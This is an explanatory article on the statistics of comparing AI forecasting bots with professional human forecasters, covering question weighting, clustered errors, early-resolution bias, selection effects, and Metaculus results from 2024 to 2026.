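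Weighting changed the rankings considerably. A simple bot that Metaculus had built on OpenAI's GPT-4o rose from 13th to 6th. It had lost more than 25 points on each of three questions about geomagnetic storms, which together now counted as one and a half questions. Another bot, written by a Metaculus employee, fell from 18th to 36th even though it had answered more than 100 questions. Metaculus argues that weighting rewards skill more because it removes noise. The changes in rank show how unstable the leaderboard was, but they don't show that the weighted ranking reflected skill more accurately. Testing that would require a second set of questions, to see which ranking better predicted the new scores.

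### The weighted t-test and the weighted bootstrap

Metaculus compares a bot with the median of the Pros' forecasts by calculating the weighted average of the bot's head-to-head scores. The standard error is the weighted standard deviation divided by the square root of the total weight. The 95% interval is the average plus or minus the standard error times a multiplier from the t distribution, with degrees of freedom equal to the total weight minus one. For a total weight of 47, the multiplier is about 2.01.

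The total weight is used as the effective number of questions. If each weight equals 1/(1 + (k − 1)r) for its cluster, the standard error is exactly correct and no other weights would give a more precise average. Both properties therefore depend on how well the weights match the real correlations.

A t-test also assumes that the average score roughly follows a bell curve. The extreme head-to-head scores noted earlier, called fat tails, make that less certain. For example, a bot that Metaculus built on Anthropic's Claude gave the song "Rockstar" a 1% chance of winning an MTV award, when the bots' median was 62%. The song won, and the bot's peer score on that question was −383. One such score lowers the average over a hundred questions by nearly four points.

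Because of the fat tails, Metaculus checked the t-test against a bootstrap, which makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. A computer draws the bot's scores at random, putting each one back before the next draw, and adds them up. In the weighted version, the chance of drawing a question is proportional to its weight, and the number of draws equals the total weight. After many repetitions, the bot counts as significantly better than the Pros if its total is positive more than 97.5% of the time, and significantly worse if less than 2.5% of the time.

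The t-test was more cautious than the bootstrap, which Metaculus had not expected. For the leading bot, the t-test gave the interval of −14 to 28 reported above, and the bootstrap gave −8 to 20. Eight bots were significantly worse than the Pros by the t-test and nine by the bootstrap. The two methods differed most for a bot with a total weight of only five, whose interval ran from −115 to 130 with the t-test and from −4 to 10 with the bootstrap. The bootstrap is unreliable with so few scores because it only redraws results that have already occurred. If a bot has five scores and all are positive, every resampled total is positive too, and the bot looks certain to be better. Metaculus therefore adopted the t-test as its standard.

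The case for the t-test is strong with fewer than ten questions but weaker with larger samples. With a total weight of 47, the t-test and the bootstrap, as Metaculus describes them, should give intervals similar in width, within about 5% of each other. The published t-test interval is nearly 50% wider than the bootstrap interval, so something other than the choice of method probably explains most of the difference. Other evaluators can't count on the t-test being more cautious with samples of that size.

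### What fixed weights miss

Metaculus concedes that the degree of correlation is often subjective, that reasonable people may disagree about the weights, and that the method does not capture the full covariance between questions. For its next tournament, it planned to set each question's weight when the question opened. That would prevent anyone from choosing weights to suit a result, though it would not make the weights more accurate.

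Better judgement in setting the weights would not solve a further problem, which is that a question has the same weight for every bot, but the correlation between score differences depends on how each bot's forecasts depart from the baseline. For example, a group of questions might ask whether a number will exceed each of several evenly spaced thresholds. With three thresholds, the chances might be 75%, 50% and 25%. If the AI is ten points above the baseline on every threshold, the effective number of questions is 2N/(N + 1), where N is the number of thresholds. For three thresholds this is 1.5, the same as Metaculus's total weight. For six it is 1.7, while the total weight is 2.4. The effective number stays below two however many thresholds the organisers add.

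With a championship the error goes the other way. If the probabilities for 64 teams add up to 100% in both sets of forecasts, an AI that is above the baseline on some teams has to be below it on others. If every team has the same chance of winning, the group has the noise of about 63 independent questions, though Metaculus's formula would count it as six. (Each of those questions is about an event with a chance of less than 2%, so none of them holds much evidence to begin with.)

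### Clustered standard errors

An evaluator can instead estimate the correlation from the scores. For tests in which questions come in related groups, Miller recommends clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences. The evaluator takes the difference between the two forecasters' scores on each question, subtracts the overall average difference, and adds up the results within each group. To get the standard error, the evaluator squares each group's total, adds the squares, takes the square root of the sum, and divides by the number of questions.

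The method accounts for correlation by adding the deviations within each cluster before squaring the total. If an AI's scores on three storm questions are each 20 points below its average, the cluster total is −60, which contributes 3,600 to the sum. If the scores were treated as independent, they would contribute 1,200. If one score is 20 above average, one is 20 below and one is exactly average, they cancel and contribute nothing. The method therefore accounts for the direction of the AI's departures from the baseline, which fixed weights cannot do.

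The correction can be large. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one, so the questions provided only about as much evidence as a ninth as many independent questions would. On RACE-H, another reading test, the ratio was 1.10. Both figures are for the scores of single models. The correction may well be smaller for excess scores, because subtracting the baseline's score removes much of the difficulty that questions in a cluster share.

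Clustering requires the evaluator to decide which questions belong together, but not how strongly they are correlated. Grouping by event puts all the mpox questions in one cluster. Grouping by date, such as the week in which questions resolve, also accounts for the correlation that a market crash creates between questions on apparently unrelated subjects. In either case, the formula assumes that different clusters are independent, and it usually needs several dozen of them. With a few large clusters, it tends to underestimate the standard error. If the evaluator puts every question into one cluster, the formula gives a standard error of exactly zero, because deviations from an average always add up to zero. Clustering therefore cannot account for a factor that affects the whole question set.

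Clustered errors also leave the average unchanged. If an evaluator weights all 1,499 questions in Bosse and colleagues' set equally, the 121 on Gaza still make up 8% of the score. Giving less weight to questions on a crowded topic reduces its influence and can therefore change a ranking. An evaluator can use both methods by weighting the questions first and then calculating clustered errors for the weighted differences.

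The bootstrap can also be clustered, by resampling whole clusters instead of single questions. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov recommend either this or clustered standard errors for rounds that contain related markets. They also calculate their standard errors from one average score per round, which amounts to clustering by date. Their published results come from a simulation with independent markets, so the correction has not yet made a difference.

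Published comparisons still often treat each question as independent. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, tested six language models on 3,000 resolved Polymarket questions. They correctly compared the models question by question, but their bootstrap resamples markets one at a time. On about 1,500 recent questions, Claude Opus 4.6 had a Brier score 0.009 worse than the older Opus 4.1, a difference they report as significant. Because they sampled from more than 600,000 markets, few of their questions are likely to concern the same event. But the recent questions include 178 on cryptocurrencies, whose prices tend to rise and fall together, and 115 on weather. A bootstrap that resamples clusters of related questions would show whether the difference remains significant. Free software such as the Python library *evalci* (2026) now computes clustered errors for comparisons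 between models.

### Questions that resolve early

Correlation between questions makes a confidence interval too narrow. The order in which questions resolve can also shift the average, and adding more questions does not correct that shift.

Many forecasting questions ask whether something will happen before a deadline. Such a question can resolve yes as soon as the event happens, but it can resolve no only when the deadline passes. Until then, every one that has resolved has resolved yes, which makes forecasters who say yes too often look better than they are.

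Metaculus illustrates this with a ten-year tournament of 100 questions, each with a 20% chance of resolving yes by the end of the decade. A perfect forecaster predicts 20% on every question, and an overoptimistic one predicts 50%. After a year, about two questions have resolved, both yes. On each, the optimist's Brier score is 0.25, better than the perfect forecaster's 0.64. After nine years, the optimist leads by about 7 points on 18 questions, and the lead would look overwhelming in a test that ignored how those questions came to be resolved. In the tenth year, 80 questions resolve no. The perfect forecaster gains 0.21 on each and finishes 9 points ahead.

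The bias can also favour forecasters who say no. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a 2021 question on whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have reached that age in 2026, so by 2025 the question could only have resolved as no. Backtests, which test a model on past questions as if their outcomes were still unknown, often include questions that resolved early because researchers collect whatever has already resolved. Paleka and colleagues found that such questions made up at least 3.8% of a 2024 dataset by Halawi and colleagues, including one on whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036, and at least 10% of a dataset by Tao and colleagues.

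Even 3.8% can matter when margins are small. If those questions all resolved yes, and an AI said 50% on each while the baseline said 20%, they would add 0.015 to the AI's average excess score. That is more than the advantage of an AI that correctly says 70% when the market says 60%.

Metaculus's solution is to leave a question out of the analysis until its scheduled resolution date, even if the answer is known sooner, though in September 2024 its public leaderboard still counted early resolutions. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's benchmark leaves out markets that are unresolved at scoring time, so it would have the same bias if it scored a round before the last deadline. For backtests, Paleka and colleagues recommend keeping only questions for which every possible answer could have been checked by the evaluation date. This leaves fewer questions, but the loss is small if organisers choose short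 deadlines from the start. Bosse and colleagues asked for questions that would resolve by the end of December 2025 and began resolving them in mid-January. By then the questions whose answer was no could be resolved too, and they made up 71% of the set.

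## Choosing a winner from many forecasters

The tests described so far compare one AI with one baseline. Tournaments, however, have dozens or hundreds of entrants, and people usually ask afterwards about the AI that came first. It won partly through skill and partly through luck on those questions, and an ordinary test doesn't correct for that luck. Statisticians call this a selection effect.

Suppose 100 bots are all exactly as accurate as the Pros, and luck affects each bot's score independently. The best of 100 draws from a bell curve is, on average, about 2.5 standard errors above the mean. With 99 questions and a standard deviation of 18 points, as in spring 2026, the standard error is 1.8 points, so the top bot would typically appear to beat the Pros by about 4.5 points per question. The usual test requires a lead of only 1.96 standard errors, and the chance that at least one of the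 100 bots would pass it is 92%.

Metaculus uses coin tosses to explain the problem. If a single coin lands heads five times in a row, it is reasonable to suspect that the coin is biased. But if someone tosses 100 fair coins five times each, about three of them will land heads every time.

The winner's score becomes more inflated as the number of entrants grows, but only slowly. The best score among ten equally skilled bots is typically about 1.5 standard errors too high, and the best among a thousand about 3.2. Correlation between the bots' scores matters more. Because the bots answer the same questions and face the same baseline, they share some of their luck, and this shared luck doesn't affect their ranking. If every pair of bots' scores has a correlation of 0.5, the winner's typical lead over the average bot falls from 2.5 standard errors to about 1.8. Shared luck still raises or lowers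 all the bots' scores against the Pros.

### Aldous's tournament

In these examples every entrant is equally good. Aldous tested whether the winner is among the best when skill varies. He reran the simulation described earlier, with its 100 questions and true chances from 5% to 95%, but with 300 contestants whose typical errors were spread evenly from 0 to 30 percentage points.

The winner most often ranked around 100th in accuracy among the 300 contestants, and the most accurate contestants never won. Aldous says this result might well make one suspect a coding error.

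His explanation is that the best contestants all make nearly the same forecasts and get nearly the same score, so they are effectively a single entry. Contestants with errors of about ten points score worse on average, but their forecasts are scattered, and a few of them happen to err towards the actual outcome on most questions. He gives the example of 100 events that each have a true chance of 50%. A perfect forecaster answers 50% every time and gets a total Brier score of 25 however the events turn out. Someone who answers 40% or 60% at random averages 26 but beats the perfect forecaster about 15% of the time, so in a tournament with dozens of such people, some of them will do so.

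A rough calculation shows why the winner comes from around 100th place. Over Aldous's 100 questions, a contestant with error e (0.10 for ten percentage points) finishes an average of 100e² behind a perfect forecaster, with a standard deviation of about 8.2e. If the luckiest of 100 such contestants gains 2.5 standard deviations, that gain is about 20.5e.

| Typical error | Average cost of the error | Gain of the luckiest of 100 | Lead over a perfect forecaster |
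|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| 5 points | 0.25 | 1.02 | 0.77 |
| 10 points | 1.00 | 2.05 | 1.05 |
| 15 points | 2.25 | 3.07 | 0.82 |
| 20 points | 4.00 | 4.09 | 0.09 |
| 30 points | 9.00 | 6.14 | −2.86 |

The lead is greatest at an error of about ten points, which is the error of the 100th contestant. Up to that point, more error adds more to the lead through luck than it takes away through inaccuracy, but beyond it the loss grows faster than the gain.

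The table also suggests that the paradox should disappear when even the best contestant has an error of ten points or more, because extra error then no longer helps a contestant win. When Aldous raised the range of errors to 5–35 points, then 10–40 and 15–45, more accurate contestants soon won more often, as expected. Even then, the winners and the top ten finishers were less concentrated among the very best contestants than he thought most people would guess.

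He also tried drawing each error from a continuous range instead of fixing its size, which made the effect stronger. In another version, half the contestants always guessed too high and the other half too low. A near-perfect forecaster then tended to win if about as many events happened as expected, but one of the biased contestants could win if many more or many fewer happened.

Aldous's main reservation about his simulation is that its contestants make independent errors. Real forecasters read much of the same evidence, so most of them probably err in the same direction on any one question. Their forecasts would then be less scattered around the truth than in the simulation, and fewer would win through individual luck.

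There is also evidence that real tournaments find skill. The Good Judgment Project moved its top performers into elite teams each year, and over the next two years, across hundreds of questions, they did not fall back towards the average. Aldous cites this result but still thinks the assumption that a good finish is strong evidence of ability deserves scrutiny. The project was promoting a whole group, though, which can be much better than average even if the order within it is mostly luck. His simulation is more troubling for claims about a single winner. It also implies that tournaments get worse at identifying the best forecaster as the leaders get closer to the truth.

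### Naming the bot in advance

The simplest remedy is to name one bot before any question resolves and test only that one. The ordinary 5% test is then valid and needs no extra questions. But the evaluator may name the wrong bot. If an unknown entrant comes first instead, its score is a reason to test it next season.

An evaluator testing all 100 bots can use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% false-positive risk by the number of tests. Each bot's average score difference then has to be 3.48 standard errors from zero instead of 1.96. For 80% power, the AI that correctly says 70% when the market says 60% would need about 1,570 questions instead of 660.

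Evaluators should fix the scoring method, weighting and cut-off date in advance, as well as the bot. Metaculus warns that once the results are known, someone can usually find a scoring method that supports the conclusion they prefer. Trying several options and reporting the best result is another way of choosing a winner from many.

### Choosing on some questions and testing on others

In September 2024, a bot called mf-bot-3 ranked 40th on the leaderboard that compared Metaculus's competing bots with one another, but first on the leaderboard that compared each bot with the Pros. It was the Claude-based bot that lost 383 points on the question about the song "Rockstar", which counted only on the first leaderboard because the Pros had not answered it. More generally, Metaculus attributed such differences between the leaderboards to noise.

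On the second leaderboard, mf-bot-3 led the Pros by about 7 points per question, the midpoint of the earlier interval of −14 to 28. That lead is only about 0.7 standard errors. If ten bots were all as good as the Pros, the best of them would typically lead by more than that through luck alone. Someone who saw only this leaderboard could easily have taken mf-bot-3 for the best bot in the tournament.

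Metaculus planned to avoid this by choosing a team of bots on one set of questions and testing it on another. The bots had more than 300 questions, and the Pros were to answer 100 of them. The organisers would use only the remaining questions to pick the ten bots whose average scores were furthest above zero relative to their uncertainty, so that no bot would be picked because of a few lucky answers. From these, they would choose the team of ten or fewer whose median forecast was most accurate on the same questions. They would then run a single test comparing the team's median with the Pros' median on the Pros' questions.

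If the two sets of questions are independent, being lucky on the first doesn't make a bot more likely to be lucky on the second. Some of the luck would carry over if both sets included questions about the same event, such as a geomagnetic storm.

The method also has drawbacks. The evaluator learns about a team's median and not about any one bot, and a noisy selection can leave out a good bot. For example, mf-bot-3 placed 40th, partly because of one question about a pop song, and would have missed the team. Metaculus lost little by using some questions only for selection, since it could not afford to have the Pros answer all of them. An evaluator who already has a market price for every question loses more, because setting aside half the questions for selection makes the smallest detectable margin 41% larger.

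For spring 2026, Metaculus used a simpler rule. According to its *FutureEval Spring Results*, the Pros faced a team of the top ten bots on a leaderboard of 173. If that leaderboard counted all 297 questions, the bots were chosen partly for their scores on the 99 questions used to compare them with the Pros. If all 173 bots were equally skilled and independent, luck alone would raise the top ten's average score by about two standard errors, or roughly 2 points per question. Real bots resemble one another, so the effect would be smaller, but the whole gap between the team and the Pros that season was 1.25 points.

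Selection also finds real skill. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of the top ten bots finished almost level with the Pros, while a team of all 274 bots trailed the Pros by about 12 points per question. A couple of points of luck could not explain a gap that large.

### Controlling the false discovery rate

When an evaluator tests many forecasters to find which ones beat a baseline, some may appear to beat it by luck. *The Copier Line* compares 527 forecasters with market prices. If all of them were exactly as good as the market, about 13 would still look significantly better. A Bonferroni correction would prevent nearly all such mistakes, but it would also miss many forecasters who really were better.

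A less strict approach is to limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the results the evaluator declares significant. If the rate is 5% and the evaluator declares 20 bots better than the baseline, about one of them will typically be there by mistake. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure keeps the rate at or below 5% as follows:

1. For each of the N bots, calculate a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if the bot and the baseline were equally accurate.
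2. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest and compare the kth smallest with 0.05 × k/N.
3. Find the largest k whose p-value is no higher than its threshold. Declare that result and all those with smaller p-values significant.

Suppose there are 100 bots and the four smallest p-values are 0.0002, 0.0012, 0.0014 and 0.0060. Their thresholds are 0.0005, 0.0010, 0.0015 and 0.0020. The third p-value is below its threshold, so if no larger p-value is below its own, the procedure accepts the first three bots. This includes the second bot, even though its p-value is above its threshold. Bonferroni, which applies the 0.0005 threshold to every bot, would accept only the first.

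The guarantee covers the list as a whole, so we can't tell from it which accepted bots are mistakes. It holds for independent tests and for many kinds of positive correlation, which we would expect between similar bots. The procedure is most useful when many bots are truly better. If only one is, that bot usually has to meet the same threshold as under Bonferroni. Neither method corrects the measured margins, so the winner's lead is still exaggerated.

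### The summer 2026 Metaculus Cup

On 5 September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest open to people and bots, for the first time. AIs also came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, the Hindustan Times reported. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winning bot, estimated that he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. He beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them. His design may be better than theirs, but if the best bots are nearly equal, luck determines which one wins.

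Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* says that a Cup season has only about fifty questions and that every forecasting competition involves a lot of luck. AIs held five of the top ten places, including first, while the season was still under way, according to Telling the Future (2026), a newsletter whose author works with the forecasting startup Preseen. But the author considers such placings closer to exhibition results than to a strict test against people.

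Suppose the winner of such a season finished 40 head-to-head points ahead of the runner-up, or 0.8 per question. If two entrants typically disagree by ten percentage points, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of about 20 points on one question and about 140 over fifty questions. Two equally skilled entrants would then finish more than 40 points apart about three times in four. If they disagreed by only five percentage points, a gap that large would still occur more than half the time.

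The Cup rewards entrants both for how close their forecasts are to the right answer and for how long they stay close, which favours a bot that can answer every question early and update its forecasts every day. The Cup also ranks individuals, so its winner may be less accurate than the Community Prediction.

The number of entrants can also mislead, because many of them answer only a few questions. In the summer 2025 Cup, one of Metaculus's own bots came 37th of 551. According to *AI Forecasting in 2026*, it was also 37th among the 51 who had answered most of the questions. Excluding the other entrants reduces the selection effect only modestly. The best score among 50 equally skilled entrants is about 2.2 standard errors too high, compared with about 3.1 among 551.

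### Three AIs in the top five

Luck is less likely to put three AIs near the top than to put one AI in first place. Suppose the Cup had 50 serious entrants, all equally skilled and with independent luck, and ten of them were AIs. An AI would win 20% of the time, but AIs would take three or more of the top five places only 5% of the time. If 20 of the 50 were AIs, the first probability would rise to 40% and the second to 31%, so three AIs near the top is surprising only if AIs were a small share of the serious entrants.

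The AIs' luck is unlikely to be independent, however. If all ten made identical forecasts, whenever one came first the others would be right behind it, so the second and third AI would add nothing to the evidence from the first. If their luck were independent, an AI's win would be followed by at least two more AIs in the next four places only about 15% of the time. The extra places count for less as the AIs become more alike. By the formula for correlated questions, three AIs whose scores had a correlation of 0.8 would count as about 1.2 independent ones.

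The correlation is probably high, because the bots run on a few companies' language models and read the news. Metaculus' *FutureEval Forecasting Bot Maker Survey*, which covered 39 bot makers in fall 2025, reported that "everyone is using frontier models". In an earlier season, Metaculus found that the choice of model seemed to matter more than anything built around it. Its own simple bots, which made one internet search and averaged five forecasts, ranked in the top six for four quarters in a row when they used the latest models. Many bots also get their news from very few places. In Metaculus' *FutureEval*, winning bots used an average of about 1.7 research sources and the others 1.0.

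The bots differ from one another, though. Some startups combine models from several companies, and the British startup Mantic gives its AI data from behind paywalls. The fall 2025 survey also concluded that design choices matter more once everyone has a strong model. Three high places therefore make it less likely that one bot was lucky, but they are much weaker evidence against luck that all the bots shared. If language models tend to expect little change, for example, a summer with few surprises would have raised all their scores.

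Liang's bot was also leading Metaculus's AI-only tournament when the Cup ended. That is further evidence of skill, but it may not be independent of the Cup result. In 2024 Metaculus also put every question from its quarterly cup into the bot tournament. If it still does, the same lucky forecasts could have helped the bot in both.

The fall Cup, which Metaculus (2026) scheduled from 28 August 2026 to 1 January 2027, offers new questions on which to test a summer winner named in advance. Among 50 equally skilled entrants, a named bot would win only 2% of the time, so a second victory would be strong evidence that it was better than most of the field. A loss would show little, since even the best entrant will usually lose. To show with 80% power over fifty questions that it was better than one particular rival, the bot would need a true advantage of about 8 points per question, if their scores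 differed by the typical 20 points. The AI that correctly says 70% when the market says 60% has an advantage of 2.2 points per question.

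## Metaculus bots against professional forecasters, 2024 to 2026

The Metaculus Cup ranks individual entrants, but Metaculus also compares the combined forecast of the best bots with that of its Pros on the same questions. It has published detailed results for five seasons between mid-2024 and spring 2026. The Pros finished ahead in all five, by 1.25 to 20 head-to-head points per question.

### How the comparison works

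The forecasters answer questions about events that haven't happened yet, so the outcomes can't be in any bot's training data. In spring 2026, Metaculus opened a new question to the bots every two hours and closed it after 90 minutes. It also gave about a third of these questions, chosen largely at random, to ten Pros, who had three days for each. The bots answered in the last 90 minutes of the Pros' three days, so both sides had access to nearly the same news. The Pros worked in a private project where they could see one another's forecasts and discuss them in comments, but neither side could see the other's forecasts.

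On a yes/no question, each team's forecast is the median of its members' probabilities. On a multiple-choice question, Metaculus takes the median for each option and rescales the medians to add up to 100%. On a numeric question, where forecasters spread their probability over a range of values, Metaculus averages these distributions. The bot team's head-to-head score against the Pro team is its excess score with the Pros' combined forecast as the baseline.

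Some conditions favour the Pros and others favour the bots. The Pros have more time and can learn from one another. But Metaculus's software rejects numeric forecasts that put almost no probability inside the question's range, which prevents faulty bots from getting their worst scores. Some bot makers also gain points on questions with whole-number answers by putting all their probability on whole numbers, which is laborious for a person to do on screen. Metaculus converts such questions, when it finds them, to a format that removes this advantage.

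### Five seasons of results

A negative score means the Pros were more accurate. All the p-values are two-sided, covering gaps in either direction. For the last two seasons, Metaculus reported one-sided values, which cover only gaps in the Pros' favour. These are converted to two-sided values in the table.

| Season | Bot team | Questions | Score per question | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
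| Third quarter (Q3) 2024 | 9 bots | 113 (weighted) | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 0.036 |
| Q4 2024 | 1 bot | 96 (weighted) | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 0.079 |
| Q1 2025 | 10 bots | 96 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 0.0014 |
| Q2 2025 | 10 bots | 93 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | 0.00001 |
| Spring 2026 | 10 bots | 99 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 0.49 |

The size of the bot team varied because the original selection method allowed any number up to ten. In Q4 2024 the team was a single bot, pgodzinai, whose forecasts had scored better than the median of any larger team. Wilson and Bash, who analysed Q1 2025 for Metaculus, report that the organisers switched to a simpler rule before they knew the results. Since then, the team has been the ten bots with the highest total scores. The organisers select the team using only questions that the Pros do not answer, and they did so in spring 2026 too, so the inflation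 of up to two points considered in the previous section does not arise.

Both 2024 seasons had only yes/no questions, and Metaculus added numeric and multiple-choice questions in Q1 2025. In 2024 it gave correlated questions less weight, so the 122 questions that both Pros and bots answered in Q4 counted as 96. Metaculus has not published a comparison of bots and Pros for its fall 2025 bot tournament.

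On questions with a true chance of 50%, a forecaster who randomly answers 21% or 79% loses to a perfect one by about 20 points per question, which was the gap between the bots and the professionals in Q2 2025. A forecaster who randomly answers 42% or 58% loses by only about 1.25 points.

In 2024 the bots were worse than the Pros mainly at distinguishing events that would happen from events that would not. In Q4, Metaculus found that the Pros' average forecast was 44 percentage points higher on questions that resolved yes than on those that resolved no. The difference was only 26 points for pgodzinai, although it was about as well calibrated as the Pros, meaning that events happened about as often as it predicted. Metaculus found that the Q3 bot team also gave too high a probability to things happening and answered related questions inconsistently. When a question about a range of values was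 split in two, the team's probabilities for the parts added up to 24% more than its probability for the whole, compared with 2% for the Pros.

### How much noise the results contain

The calculation that gave a standard deviation of about 18 points for spring 2026 also works for the earlier seasons. The figures below are calculated from the published intervals. The third column shows the smallest true gap that had an 80% chance of being detected in that season.

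| Season | Standard deviation per question | Smallest detectable gap | Questions needed if the observed gap were the true one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | 57 points | 15 points | 200 |
| Q4 2024 | 49 points | 14 points | 240 |
| Q1 2025 | 53 points | 15 points | 70 |
| Q2 2025 | 42 points | 12 points | 34 |
| Spring 2026 | 18 points | 5 points | 1,650 |

Between Q2 2025 and spring 2026, the noise fell from 42 points to 18 because the two teams' forecasts had moved closer together. On yes/no questions near 50%, these figures would correspond to typical disagreements of about 20 and 9 percentage points. The gap fell by a factor of 16 while the noise fell by only 2.3, so 93 questions were more than enough to show that the Pros were ahead in 2025, but a slightly larger season was far too small in 2026. With about 100 Pro questions per season and three seasons a year, collecting 1,650 questions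 would take more than five years, and both the bots and the Pros would change in that time.

One question from Q4 2024 shows where the noise comes from. Forecasters estimated the probability that Nvidia would be the world's most valuable company at the end of the year. The Pros knew it was worth $3.6 trillion and gave a probability of 72%. The bot Pgodzinai wrongly put its value at $1.2 trillion and gave a probability of 3%. Nvidia did not finish first, so the bot gained 124 points, enough to raise its average for the season by up to 1.3 points. Metaculus concedes that the Pros' analysis of this question was better and that the bot was lucky.

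Looking only at the most extreme scores can be misleading, because those are the questions where events went against the bot or against the Pros. On pgodzinai's five worst questions, it gave probabilities of 12% to 23% and every event happened. Metaculus points out that this would occur less than once in a thousand times if the bot's forecasts had been right. On the bot's five best questions, the Pros gave probabilities of 62% to 91% and none of the events happened, which by the same calculation would occur about once in 2,000 times if the Pros had been right.

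### Reading a gap that is not significant

Metaculus headlined its Q4 2024 results "Bots Are Closing The Gap" and reported that the Pros were better, but not with statistical significance. A reader commented that, on a quick reading, she took this to mean bots were almost as good as Pros. She pointed out that a comparison on a single question could have given the same non-significant result. Metaculus agreed that the title was a bit dramatic. The gap had narrowed by 2.4 points since the previous quarter, but the standard error of that change was about 7.3 points.

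The confidence interval is more informative than the significance test alone. Neither Q4 2024 nor spring 2026 produced a significant result, but the Q4 2024 interval included a Pro lead of almost 19 points, while the spring 2026 interval included a lead of no more than about 5. Significance can also depend on the choice of test. The Pros' lead in Q4 2024 had a two-sided p-value of 0.079, but it would have been significant under the one-sided test that Metaculus used for its later seasons, with a p-value of about 0.04.

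The earlier formulas for the log score imply that when one forecaster is exactly right and disagreements are small, the expected margin is half the square of the standard deviation, with both measured before Metaculus multiplies by 100. In spring 2026 the standard deviation was 0.18, so if the Pros had given the true chance on every question and the bots had caused every disagreement, the Pros would have won by about 0.016 on average, or 1.6 points. This estimate is rough, because more than a third of the questions were not yes/no. If the two teams had been equally accurate, the expected gap would have been zero. The standard error was 1.8 points, so the observed gap of 1.25 points fits either possibility.

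### Testing for a tie

An ordinary significance test starts from the assumption that the two teams are equal and measures the evidence against it. A lack of strong evidence does not show that they are equal, and Metaculus warns against treating the spring result as a tie. Showing that two forecasters are practically equal requires an equivalence test, which starts from the assumption that they differ by at least a chosen margin and measures the evidence against that.

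The evaluator decides how large a gap would matter, say five points. She runs two one-sided tests, one to rule out a Pro lead of five points or more and the other to rule out a bot lead of that size. If she can rule out both at the 5% level, she can call the teams equivalent to within five points. This is the same as checking that a 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely between −5 and 5.

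For spring 2026, the 90% interval runs from −4.3 to 1.8, which rules out a Pro lead above about 4.3 points and a bot lead above about 1.8. The teams would pass an equivalence test with a limit of five points but fail one with a limit of four. Metaculus doesn't specify a limit in its report, and an analyst who chose one after seeing the interval could determine the test's result.

A limit of five points would also be too generous, because it would count the bots as equivalent even to exactly correct Pros if those Pros would have led by only about 1.6 points. Stricter limits need many more questions. With the noise of spring 2026, two equally accurate teams would need about 700 questions for an 80% chance of passing with a limit of two points, and about 2,800 with a limit of one.

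### Whether the bots improved

The change between seasons is much clearer than the remaining gap between the bots and the professionals. The bot team's score rose by 18.8 points from Q2 2025 to spring 2026, which is four times the standard error of 4.7 points. The 95% interval for the rise is roughly 9 to 28 points.

This comparison slightly overstates the bots' improvement, because Q2 2025 was their worst season and probably involved some bad luck. Metaculus could not find a trend across the first four seasons and suggested that the true score might have been about −15 throughout. The precision-weighted average of those seasons is −14.9, and if the true gap had stayed constant, differences as large as those between the four seasons would still occur about three times in ten. Spring 2026 was 13.7 points better than this average, or 4.4 standard errors, so luck in how events turned out is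 a poor explanation for the improvement.

The questions differed between seasons. Multiple-choice questions, on which the bots had done worst, fell from 18% of the shared questions in Q2 2025 to 9% in spring 2026. Reweighting the Q2 scores for each question type to match the spring proportions changes the bots' score from −20.0 to −18.7, so the change in mix explains only 1.3 points of the difference between seasons. Research or good judgement may also have mattered less on the spring questions, but the scores alone are not enough to tell.

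The Pros may also have improved, in which case the bots would have had to improve just as much to keep the gap the same. Metaculus suggested that the Pros got better during the first year as they practised together and got better AI tools for research, though the Pros it asked credited teamwork more than the tools. A simple Metaculus bot based on GPT-4o came 4th of 55 in Q3 2024, then 17th of 44, 44th of 45 and 82nd of 96, which suggests that its competitors were improving even though the gap to the Pros was not closing. This evidence is weak, since Metaculus changed the bot's news source and made small changes to its prompt, and a similar bot based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved up and down the rankings.

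Better models are a likely reason for the improvement in 2026. In Q2 2025, most bot makers avoided OpenAI's o3, then the strongest model in Metaculus's tests, because of its cost. In spring 2026, according to Metaculus, nine of the ten highest-placed bot makers who answered its survey used the newer GPT-5.4. The software built around the models also seems to have mattered more than before. The best of Metaculus's own simple bots finished 18th of 173, after coming second a year earlier.

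### Results by question type

The table gives the bot team's average score for each type of question, with the number of questions in brackets.

| Question type | Q1 2025 | Q2 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | −9.8 (48) | −14.8 (55) | −2.5 (63) |
| Multiple-choice | −37.5 (24) | −32.9 (17) | −5.0 (9) |
| Numeric | −8.7 (20) | −23.2 (21) | +3.5 (21) |

(In spring 2026 the Pros answered 27 numeric questions, and the 21 in the table are those with a continuous range of answers.)

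Wilson and Bash suggest that the bots did worse in Q1 2025 than in 2024 because of the new multiple-choice questions, and the scores are consistent with this. On yes/no questions alone, the bots scored −9.8, between their scores for the two 2024 seasons. Over the first two quarters of 2025, they scored about 22 points lower on multiple-choice than on yes/no questions, a difference of about 2.6 standard errors if the noise was similar for all question types. This is fairly good evidence that the bots were weaker on multiple-choice questions, though comparing three question types makes it more likely that a difference this large would appear by chance.

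The spring differences are much less reliable. If the standard deviation were 18 points for every question type, the 95% intervals would be about ±4.5 points for yes/no questions, ±8 for numeric and ±14 for multiple-choice. All three include zero. The bots' lead on numeric questions might be real, but 21 questions are too few to show it. Metaculus also advises against relying heavily on the breakdown.

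### Winning more questions but few points

In spring 2026 the Pros beat the bots on 64% of the questions, or about 63 of 99. If each side had been equally likely to win each question, a count at least this lopsided would occur only about 1% of the time. The Pros' lead in wins was therefore statistically significant, but the two teams were almost level on points because, as Metaculus notes, the bots won many of their questions by larger margins.

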